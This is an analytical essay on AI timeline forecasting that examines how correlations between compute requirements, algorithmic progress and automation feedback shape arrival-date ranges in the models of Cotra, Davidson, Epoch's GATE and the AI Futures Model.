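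Cotra expected researchers to need years of accumulated know-how to shorten horizon lengths, so she found a horizon of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more likely over time. Shortening the horizon could reduce the compute requirement by 5 or 6 orders of magnitude if the horizon is several months, but by almost nothing if it is already a few seconds.

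How forecasters measure progress can also create a positive correlation between requirements and algorithmic progress. Suppose a transformative system needs a capability score 6 points above today's. Leading models have gained 0.6 points a year, while physical compute has grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

- If each OOM of compute is worth 0.5 points, compute supplied 0.35 points a year and algorithms the other 0.25, equivalent to 0.5 OOM. The gap is 12 OOM, effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM a year, and the wait is 10 years.
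- If each OOM is worth only 0.3 points, the gap is 20 OOM. But algorithms now get credit for 0.39 points a year, or 1.3 OOM, so effective compute grows by 2 OOM a year and the wait is still 10 years.

A simulation that drew the gap and the algorithmic rate separately could pair 12 OOM with growth of 2 OOM a year, or 20 OOM with 1.2. The resulting waits of 6 and 16.7 years fit neither reading of the data. The cancellation works only if physical compute keeps growing at its past rate and the forecaster defines the requirement by a level of performance. It doesn't apply to Cotra's requirement, which depends on the size of the brain.

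The correlation could be negative because a problem that takes a lot of compute to solve may also be one where algorithms improve slowly. If a skill takes months of experience to learn, researchers may also need months to find out whether a new training method teaches it better. If most of the compute goes to simulating the environment, a better learning algorithm may not reduce the total much. Cotra also considered the possibility that the usual training methods would get stuck in poor solutions, which would vastly outnumber the good ones. The compute requirement would then be enormous, and minor improvements to the algorithms wouldn't reduce it much.

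Inefficiency is a good reason to expect a higher limit on total progress, while slow experiments are a good reason to expect a lower annual rate. A sensible simulation could therefore correlate the requirement positively with the limit, as Cotra's settings do, and try both positive and negative correlations with the rate. A single correlation would not distinguish a requirement that is high because the algorithm is inefficient from one that is high because the environment takes a lot of compute to run, and these have opposite implications for future progress.

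### Testing where past gains came from

Historical evidence could help if it showed whether algorithmic gains are larger for larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. In a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, they varied the activation function, the encoding of word positions, the normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach the same error on held-out text. Most changes reduced that compute by less than a factor of two.

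The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together produced a measured gain of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for replacing an older type of network. Published estimates for changes not tested in these experiments were 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, about 1.7-fold for better tokenisers and up to 3-fold for better data. With these included, the total gain at small scale was still under 100-fold.

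They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with compute. One series used modern Transformers. Another used Transformers without the main improvements made since 2017, and a third used LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Transformers replaced. The largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. In each series, the loss above the irreducible minimum fell as a power of compute:

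excess loss = A × C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for modern Transformers, 0.089 for the older version and 0.067 for LSTMs. The two Transformer exponents are so close that the improvements since 2017 seem to give about the same gain at any scale. The LSTM exponent is clearly lower, so the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. If an LSTM trained with C FLOP matches a modern Transformer, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, which means it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

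The change from LSTMs to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. The Chinchilla finding, which corrected OpenAI's 2020 advice to favour parameters over data, gives another 3.7-fold, and the remaining changes give 2.6-fold.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Does it grow with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
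| Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters | 3.7-fold | Yes, at large scales |
| All the other changes included | 2.6-fold | Assumed not to |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 88% of the logarithm of the gain does |

In its version for the 2026 ICML conference, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a higher total gain of 6,930-fold. The revised total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Both versions attribute nearly 90% of the gain, measured logarithmically, to changes that matter more at larger scales.

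The total is much less certain than that division. The extrapolation covers about 5 OOM of compute, and it has the same pivot problem as K and α in Cotra's formula. When Gundlach's team varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% either way, with the lines pivoting at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they instead fixed the coefficients, which made the lines pivot at 1 FLOP, the total ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is more sensible because it keeps the loss they measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

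### What gains that grow with compute imply

If researchers discover a design whose advantage grows with compute C as C^s, a requirement of 10^R FLOP falls by sR OOM plus a constant. Higher requirements therefore fall further, and the difference between any two is multiplied by 1 − s. If s is 0.28, requirements that were 8 OOM apart end up 5.8 OOM apart. Such a discovery would create a positive correlation between the requirement and algorithmic progress, which would narrow the range of arrival dates.

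The Chinchilla correction is an even stronger example. According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, its advantage grows roughly as C^0.51 at large scales. A developer who would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP under the old advice saves 2.6 OOM, and one who would have needed 10³⁵ saves 6.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 8 OOM to 4. These runs are far larger than any DeepMind used to fit its law, and developers would probably have noticed the mistake before reaching such scales. The calculation also assumes a fixed level of performance. In Cotra's formula, which fixes the number of parameters instead, the same discovery raised the requirement.

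Two past discoveries are a small sample for predicting the next ones. The evidence also concerns error in predicting text, and a transformative system may depend on other abilities. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, says that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably also works better at larger scales, but finds no conclusive evidence. It also cites work in which the benefit of filtering training data shrinks as compute grows, so filtering would lower high compute requirements less than low ones.

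On the other hand, the share of gains that grow with compute may be even larger than Gundlach's team estimated. They treated the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant factor of two. Forethought points to two other papers, one of which found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Although the papers disagree about the size of the gain, both found that it rises with compute.

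The effect on the average rate of progress is harder to predict. By Forethought's account of the original findings, algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, but only 155-fold if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 in the second. A forecaster could conclude that progress at fixed compute will be slow, and so use a lower rate. But if larger training runs open up new kinds of improvement, results at small scales may not predict what researchers will find at 10³² FLOP, which would justify a wider range instead.

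### Counting the same progress twice

Double counting means reducing the compute requirement twice for the same improvement. It makes dates too early even if the forecaster has chosen the right correlation, so it is a separate mistake from ignoring a correlation.

Cotra based the 5-OOM spread in her lifetime and evolution multipliers on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. She then lowered the requirement for each year of expected progress after 2020. This counts progress twice if the low end of the spread represents improvements that researchers might make by 2040, but not if the spread represents uncertainty about how efficient algorithms already were in 2020.

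A forecaster can check for double-counting by imagining that all algorithmic progress stopped in 2020. The spread in compute requirements should stay the same, because it describes what the algorithms of that year could do. Suppose a forecaster instead starts at 10³⁵ FLOP, extends the range down to 10³⁰ because better algorithms may save 5 OOM, and then subtracts 3 OOM for progress by 2040. The low end is now 10²⁷ FLOP, 8 OOM below the starting point, although the forecaster believes in only 5 OOM of improvement. Cotra defined her distribution by 2020 algorithms, which suggests that it doesn't double-count progress. Requirements and progress should still be positively correlated, because algorithms that were less efficient than expected in 2020 have more room to improve.

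Cotra's definition of the requirement also contains a smaller ambiguity. Her "2020 algorithms" include what researchers could design with two to five years of effort. This is consistent if each later year gets the same allowance, but the forecast date is then when a project becomes feasible with a few more years of work. A forecaster who treats it as the date of the finished system counts those years' algorithmic progress too early. That progress is worth 0.3 to 0.7 OOM at Cotra's average rate, and 1 to 2.4 OOM if algorithms improve threefold a year.

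The findings on Transformers make the problem more serious, because measured efficiency can rise as models get larger even if nobody invents anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a constant factor of two.

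Cotra estimated her data requirement partly from OpenAI's 2020 experiments on Transformers, so K and α already reflect the Transformer's growing advantage at large scales. A forecaster who lowers her requirement using a rate of algorithmic progress measured against older networks counts some of that advantage twice.

The estimate of algorithmic progress since 2020 depends on what counts as an algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post whose author claims no expertise in training language models, estimates that changes to the core learning method, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018. On this narrow definition, progress has been about 30% a year, or 0.11 orders of magnitude, which is within the range Cotra assumed.

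The post also checks its account against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post roughly attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning methods, 2.5-fold to running the hardware more efficiently and 8-fold to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 0.29 OOM a year, about twice Cotra's rate. Better data reduces the compute a developer needs, just as a better network does, so a forecast of dates should normally include it. The figures for individual causes are guesses, but they show why people can disagree about whether Cotra's rate was badly wrong even when they look at the same record.

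Double counting can also happen on the supply side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a developer whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When the developer buys more chips, communication between them becomes harder and utilisation falls to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Someone who records this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, and also assumes 60% utilisation when counting the new chips, has counted the engineers' work twice.

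### When compute growth drives algorithmic growth

So far ρ has described a link between the requirement and algorithmic progress. A positive correlation between the gap and a usually narrows the range of dates. Algorithmic progress can also be correlated with p, the annual growth of physical compute. Since g = p + a, a positive correlation between p and a makes growth more uncertain and widens the range. A simulation that includes only one of these correlations can therefore produce a range that is too narrow or too wide.

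Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the second link. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute used for experiments, and that ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the algorithmic multiplier, E is experimental compute, and λ and β are positive constants. The proportional growth rate of A is itself proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If experimental compute grows in step with training compute, halving the growth rate of training compute eventually halves the growth rate of A as well.

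If the gap is 10 OOMs, and physical compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, the wait is 8.3 years. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the wait is 11.8 years. If algorithmic progress halves too, it is 16.7 years. Whitfill and colleagues also describe a version in which algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour as well as compute. If the two matter equally, and compute growth halves while labour growth holds steady, the wait is about 13.8 years. Linking algorithmic progress to compute growth would barely widen the Direct Approach's range for growth, but it matters more to a forecaster who thinks compute growth could slow sharply.

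Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete. They use OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, agents can complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. To check their model, they compared AI models of different sizes within two families, each trained with the same methods. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, as their model predicts. But other theoretical models predict this too, and the comparison doesn't test whether experimental compute causes algorithmic progress.

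Some historical evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends on compute. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the essential ideas existed long before anyone could implement and test them in working systems. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* likewise warns against reading a breakdown of past gains as a list of separate causes, because the efficiency gains might not have happened without more compute. Gains that grow with scale strengthen the argument, because they are easy to miss in a small experiment and become obvious only when someone can run a large one.

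The best evidence on the other side comes from Peter Barnett (2025), who estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that used significant resources, the amount doubled every year, but he concluded that even strict limits on experimental compute, such as the amount used to train GPT-2 or a cluster of eight leading chips, would be unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His result covers which innovations researchers could have developed under a limit, not how much each one contributes at the scale of a leading model. If a few discoveries provide most of the gain, as Gundlach's team found, the share of innovations still possible under a limit is a poor estimate of how much progress would remain.

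The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that compute and algorithmic efficiency grow independently, but not to fix the ratio between their growth rates. A forecaster can let a share of algorithmic growth (a) rise and fall with compute growth (p), and try values for that share from none to all. If compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, the model rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers speed up that progress without more compute.

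## Models in which progress feeds back on itself

In a model with a feedback loop, the pace of progress depends on the compute requirement even when a forecaster samples every input independently. AI systems that fall well short of the requirement may still do part of the research that improves algorithms and chips. If they do, progress speeds up before developers reach the requirement, and how soon it speeds up may depend on how large the requirement is.

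Let D be the distance in OOM from today's effective compute to the requirement, and g the initial growth rate. Suppose that over the last W OOM, the share of research that AI can do rises evenly from none to all. Researchers move to the work that remains, so progress runs at twice its original pace when AI does half the research and at four times when it does three quarters. The time needed for each OOM falls evenly from 1/g years to zero, so the last W OOM take half as long as they otherwise would. The wait is

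t = (D − W/2) / g.

Tom Davidson makes the same assumption in a footnote to his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. The next table applies the formula to three distances, with initial growth of 1 OOM a year. W is the width of the automation window.

| Automation window | D = 6 | D = 10 | D = 14 | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no feedback) | 6 years | 10 years | 14 years | 8 years |
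| Always 4 OOM wide | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years | 8 years |
| Always opens 4 OOM above today's level | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| 6, 4 and 2 OOM wide | 3 years | 8 years | 13 years | 10 years |

Feedback makes every arrival date earlier, but it narrows the range of dates only if the window in which AI helps is wider for higher compute requirements. If the window is the same width for every requirement, all the dates move earlier by the same two years. If it always opens at the same level of effective compute, AI has longer to help when the requirement is higher, and the range halves. If the window is narrower for higher requirements, the range widens.

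Initial growth is the same in every case, but the average growth rate over the whole wait changes with distance. With a constant window, it falls from 1.5 OOM a year at the shortest distance to 1.17 at the longest, so requirement and average growth are negatively correlated. With a fixed opening level, it rises from 1.2 to 1.56, so the correlation is positive. A forecaster who checks only the correlations between inputs would miss both relationships.

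### Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement but replaced her fixed growth paths with a model of the economy. His target was AI that could do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional, which he assumed would take 1 OOM more compute than transformative AI. His median estimate for this requirement was about 10³⁶ FLOP. The report bases that figure on 2020 algorithms and the online version bases it on 2022 algorithms, a difference of about 0.24 OOM at his rate of algorithmic progress.

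His new input was the effective FLOP gap, the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them. His best guess was 4 OOM, and he thought anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence is thin and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 5 OOM.
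- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. Extrapolated "heroically", as he put it, a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about 2 OOM.
- If training on short tasks is enough for the first 20% but the rest needs training with horizons of months, the gap is more than 5 OOM.

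At each step, the simulation calculates the share of tasks AI can automate from the effective compute of the largest training run. Automation adds to the labour available for software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy. Better software, better chips and a richer economy make the next training run larger. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending on research and training grows faster.

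Davidson estimated from past data that doubling cumulative spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while doubling cumulative spending on software research gives only 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Hardware research also needs equipment, and software research needs compute for experiments, so progress would still be limited even with unlimited AI labour.

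With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the gap took about 12 years without automation and 5 with it. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated that at the start of this period, when AI could do 20% of tasks in the general economy, it would speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions and 1.8 on somewhat aggressive ones.

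### How the simulation drew its inputs

Davidson sampled the inputs with correlations between them. Users can change these rank correlations in a table, according to the instructions for the code, Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*. Davidson chose a strong positive correlation between the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment, and medium correlations between the requirement and two other inputs. A higher requirement tended to come with a larger effective FLOP gap, which narrows the range of dates. It also tended to come with slower growth in investment, because a harder problem means that spending has already risen a long way. This second correlation widens the range. Davidson thought he had probably set the correlations too high and so exaggerated the extreme outcomes.

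Every input except the requirement had a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. According to the report, half of the draws fell between the conservative value and the best guess and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, so none fell outside that range. In the code's instructions, the outer values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside them. The two accounts probably describe different versions.

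Discarding impossible combinations created another dependence. If a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, the program kept the requirement and redrew the other inputs. This correlates the requirement with the gap even if the two were independent before. Suppose the requirement is 3, 5 or 7 OOM away and the gap is 2, 4 or 6 OOM, with each value equally likely. If the program rejects any gap larger than the distance to the requirement, the average gap is 2 OOM for the nearest requirement, 3 for the middle one and 4 for the farthest. The overall average falls from 4 to 3. In Davidson's simulation, the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 OOM.

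Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes two sets of results, a main set based on 10,000 draws and an aggressive one. The aggressive set changed only the distribution for the compute requirement, lowering its median to about 10³¹ FLOP.

| Percentile | Full automation possible, median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Full automation possible, median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
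| 10th | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20th | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90th | after 2100 | 2054 |

In the main version, 89% of runs reached full automation before 2100. The median was about ten years earlier than Cotra's, although the target was harder. Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help with research and economic growth, and two to faster growth in spending on training. He also cut the probability that the requirement exceeds the evolution anchor from 10% to 4%, which accounts for part of the reduction in late arrivals independently of feedback.

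These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency was doubling only every 2.5 years, and John Crox's 2025 recalculation with faster growth and a lower compute requirement moved the central date to late 2028. Davidson's model is still useful for showing how the requirement affects the spread of dates. Even with feedback, the dates had a long late tail, and lowering the median requirement by five orders of magnitude brought the 20th percentile forward by 4 years, the median by nearly 10 and the 80th percentile by 26.

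### How much the gap narrows the dates

Davidson also compared his model's dates with Cotra's for three requirements, and gave the higher ones larger gaps.

| Requirement | Effective FLOP gap | Date in Cotra's model | Date in Davidson's model | Shift he reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOM | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOM | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOM | 2062 | 2050 | 8 years |

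The shift in the last row doesn't match its dates, since 2062 and 2050 are 12 years apart. His model narrows the range from 19 years to 12 if both dates are right, but by only 3 years if the shift is right and one of the dates is wrong.

The simple formula explains most of this. If automation rises evenly, going from 20% to 100% takes four fifths of the window, so gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOM mean windows of 3.75, 5 and 7.5 OOM. At 0.4 OOM a year, roughly the growth Davidson expected without automation, feedback saves 4.7, 6.3 and 9.4 years. The agreement is partly luck, because his dates include other changes, such as faster growth in spending. But it suggests that the dates move closer together because he paired high requirements with large gaps. If every row had a gap of 4 OOM, feedback would save 6.3 years in each under the formula, and the range of dates would stay just as wide.

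Counterintuitively, a larger gap brings full automation sooner if the requirement is held fixed, because AI starts to help earlier. Davidson concluded that avoiding full automation by 2060 would probably take both a very high requirement and a narrow gap.

Part of this dependence is an artifact of the code, which spaces all the automation thresholds in proportion to the gap. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP and a gap of 4 OOM, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and 5% at about 10^30.6. If a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the 20% threshold at 10³², the gap becomes 7 OOM and the 5% threshold falls to 10^29.5. Investors then respond about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. A simulation that raises the requirement this way overstates how much feedback narrows the range of dates, because the higher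 requirement automatically brings earlier investment.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy, took over both of Davidson's main inputs. Its central requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 FLOP, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Between the start of the gap and the requirement, each OOM of effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. If the gap is Δ OOM, the requirement is T and effective compute is C, the share of the remaining tasks that AI can do is

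1 − (log T − log C) / Δ.

The share of remaining tasks automated is 0 when effective compute is below the gap and 1 when it is above the requirement. With an illustrative gap of 4 OOM, effective compute of 10^34.5 FLOP automates half of the remaining tasks if the requirement is 10^36.5 FLOP. If the requirement is 10^33, AI can already do all the tasks, and if it is 10^41, automation has not risen above its starting level. At that level of compute, the requirement's 8-OOM range therefore covers every possible outcome, from no added automation to full automation.

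T and Δ are separate inputs, so changing only the requirement, T, moves the whole window without widening it. This is the constant-width case in the first table, where feedback shifts the dates but does not change their range. A user who wants higher requirements to come with earlier partial automation has to raise Δ as well.

Investment adds a second link between the compute requirement and growth. Davidson assumed how quickly spending would grow, while GATE calculates it using a hypothetical planner who divides the economy's output between consumption and investment to maximize people's welfare over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the requirement. A low requirement probably justifies heavy investment at once because large returns would come soon, while a very high one gives less reason to hurry. Low requirements would then coincide with fast growth, which would widen the range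 of arrival dates. Adjustment costs limit this effect by making rapid expansion expensive.

Perfect foresight is a strange assumption for a study of uncertainty. If a forecaster runs *GATE* once with a requirement of 10³³ FLOP and once with 10⁴¹, the planners in each run know the requirement, which nobody in the real world does. *GATE* has an optional extension in which investors have beliefs about how compute translates into automation and revise them as they see results. Its developers expect uncertainty to reduce investment. If they are right, the width of the requirement distribution would directly affect the supply of compute, so a forecaster could not estimate the two separately and combine them afterwards.

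### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, bases its compute requirement on the length of coding task that AI can complete, rather than on the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the method, which uses task-length estimates from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Whitfill and colleagues also forecast this kind of measure. The forecaster guesses what task length would allow AI to replace a project's entire coding staff, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The model converts the past trend in task length from calendar time to effective compute, then extends the trend to that length to get the compute requirement. The model's later steps could use a requirement from the biological anchors report instead.

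The required task length is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, asks whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. But 100 years is only about ten doublings longer than a month, a difference of 3.4 years at the recent pace of one doubling roughly every four months. The shape of the trend matters at least as much. The developers expect each doubling to be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of any length would have an infinite task length. If the trend is a plain exponential instead and Kokotajlo's other inputs stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives five years later, in 2034.

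The simulation samples the required task length, the current doubling time and the change in difficulty from one doubling to the next. It also samples inputs for the period after coding is automated, such as how quickly AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The developers correlated the inputs for coding with those for research taste.

A reader argued in the comments that some of the uncertainties should have been linked differently. The reader wrote that the case for an ever-steeper trend concerns how task length relates to ability, not how fast ability itself will grow, so it should not bring the Automated Coder closer. One of the developers replied that a very long task length is direct evidence that a system can automate coding, whatever the shape of the trend. The reader still has a point about sampling, because anyone who expects task length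 to rise steeply near human ability should also expect an Automated Coder to have a very long task length. Kokotajlo similarly doubts that he should keep the required length fixed after switching to an exponential trend. Drawing the shape and the required length independently would then make the range of dates too wide, much as drawing K and α independently does in Cotra's formula.

In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The curve has to match the developers' estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today and reach 100% at the requirement. A higher requirement therefore stretches the curve instead of shifting it, so AI helps for longer before the requirement is met. This resembles the third row of the first table, in which feedback narrows the range of dates. It is the most convincing of the three treatments, because evidence about what AI can already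 do doesn't change when a forecaster becomes more pessimistic about the hardest tasks.

The narrowing is probably modest, though, because coding is only part of research. Faster coding leaves projects short of compute for experiments, and ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Suppose, for the cases in the first table, that automation can at most double the pace of progress and that the time per OOM falls evenly by half. With a window that always starts 4 OOM above today's level, the three waits become 5.5, 8.5 and 11.5 years. Their range is 6 years, compared with 4 under unlimited feedback and 8 with none.

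The developers' revisions show how much the forecast dates depend on assumptions about this feedback. Their previous model, from April 2025, implicitly assumed that AI which doubled research output would double the pace of progress forever. Correcting this, along with overestimates of how much early systems would help, delayed the forecast date for superhuman coding by about two years. All the changes to the model together delayed it by about three to five years, more than the new evidence from those months did.

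After the Automated Coder arrives, the structure of the model spreads the dates out again. A commenter noticed that changing an input that describes only the trend in task length also lengthened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the developers tested this by delaying the Automated Coder in two ways. Weakening the acceleration in task length put it in January 2040, and lengthening the current doubling time put it in December 2039. Superintelligence followed four years and two months later in both cases. He concluded that the delay itself probably mattered most, because compute grows more slowly by 2040. A later Automated Coder therefore means a longer wait for superintelligence, even if the model's inputs are uncorrelated.

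The chosen correlations add to the effect. In 17% of all simulations, improvements in research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the April 2025 model. Among simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, the share is about 35%. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier superhuman coding goes with sharper acceleration. If superhuman coding comes late, developers will have accumulated vast amounts of compute, and the methods that achieve it may be so inefficient that they leave much room for improvement. Progress could then be extremely fast, which would bring the dates for superintelligence closer together.
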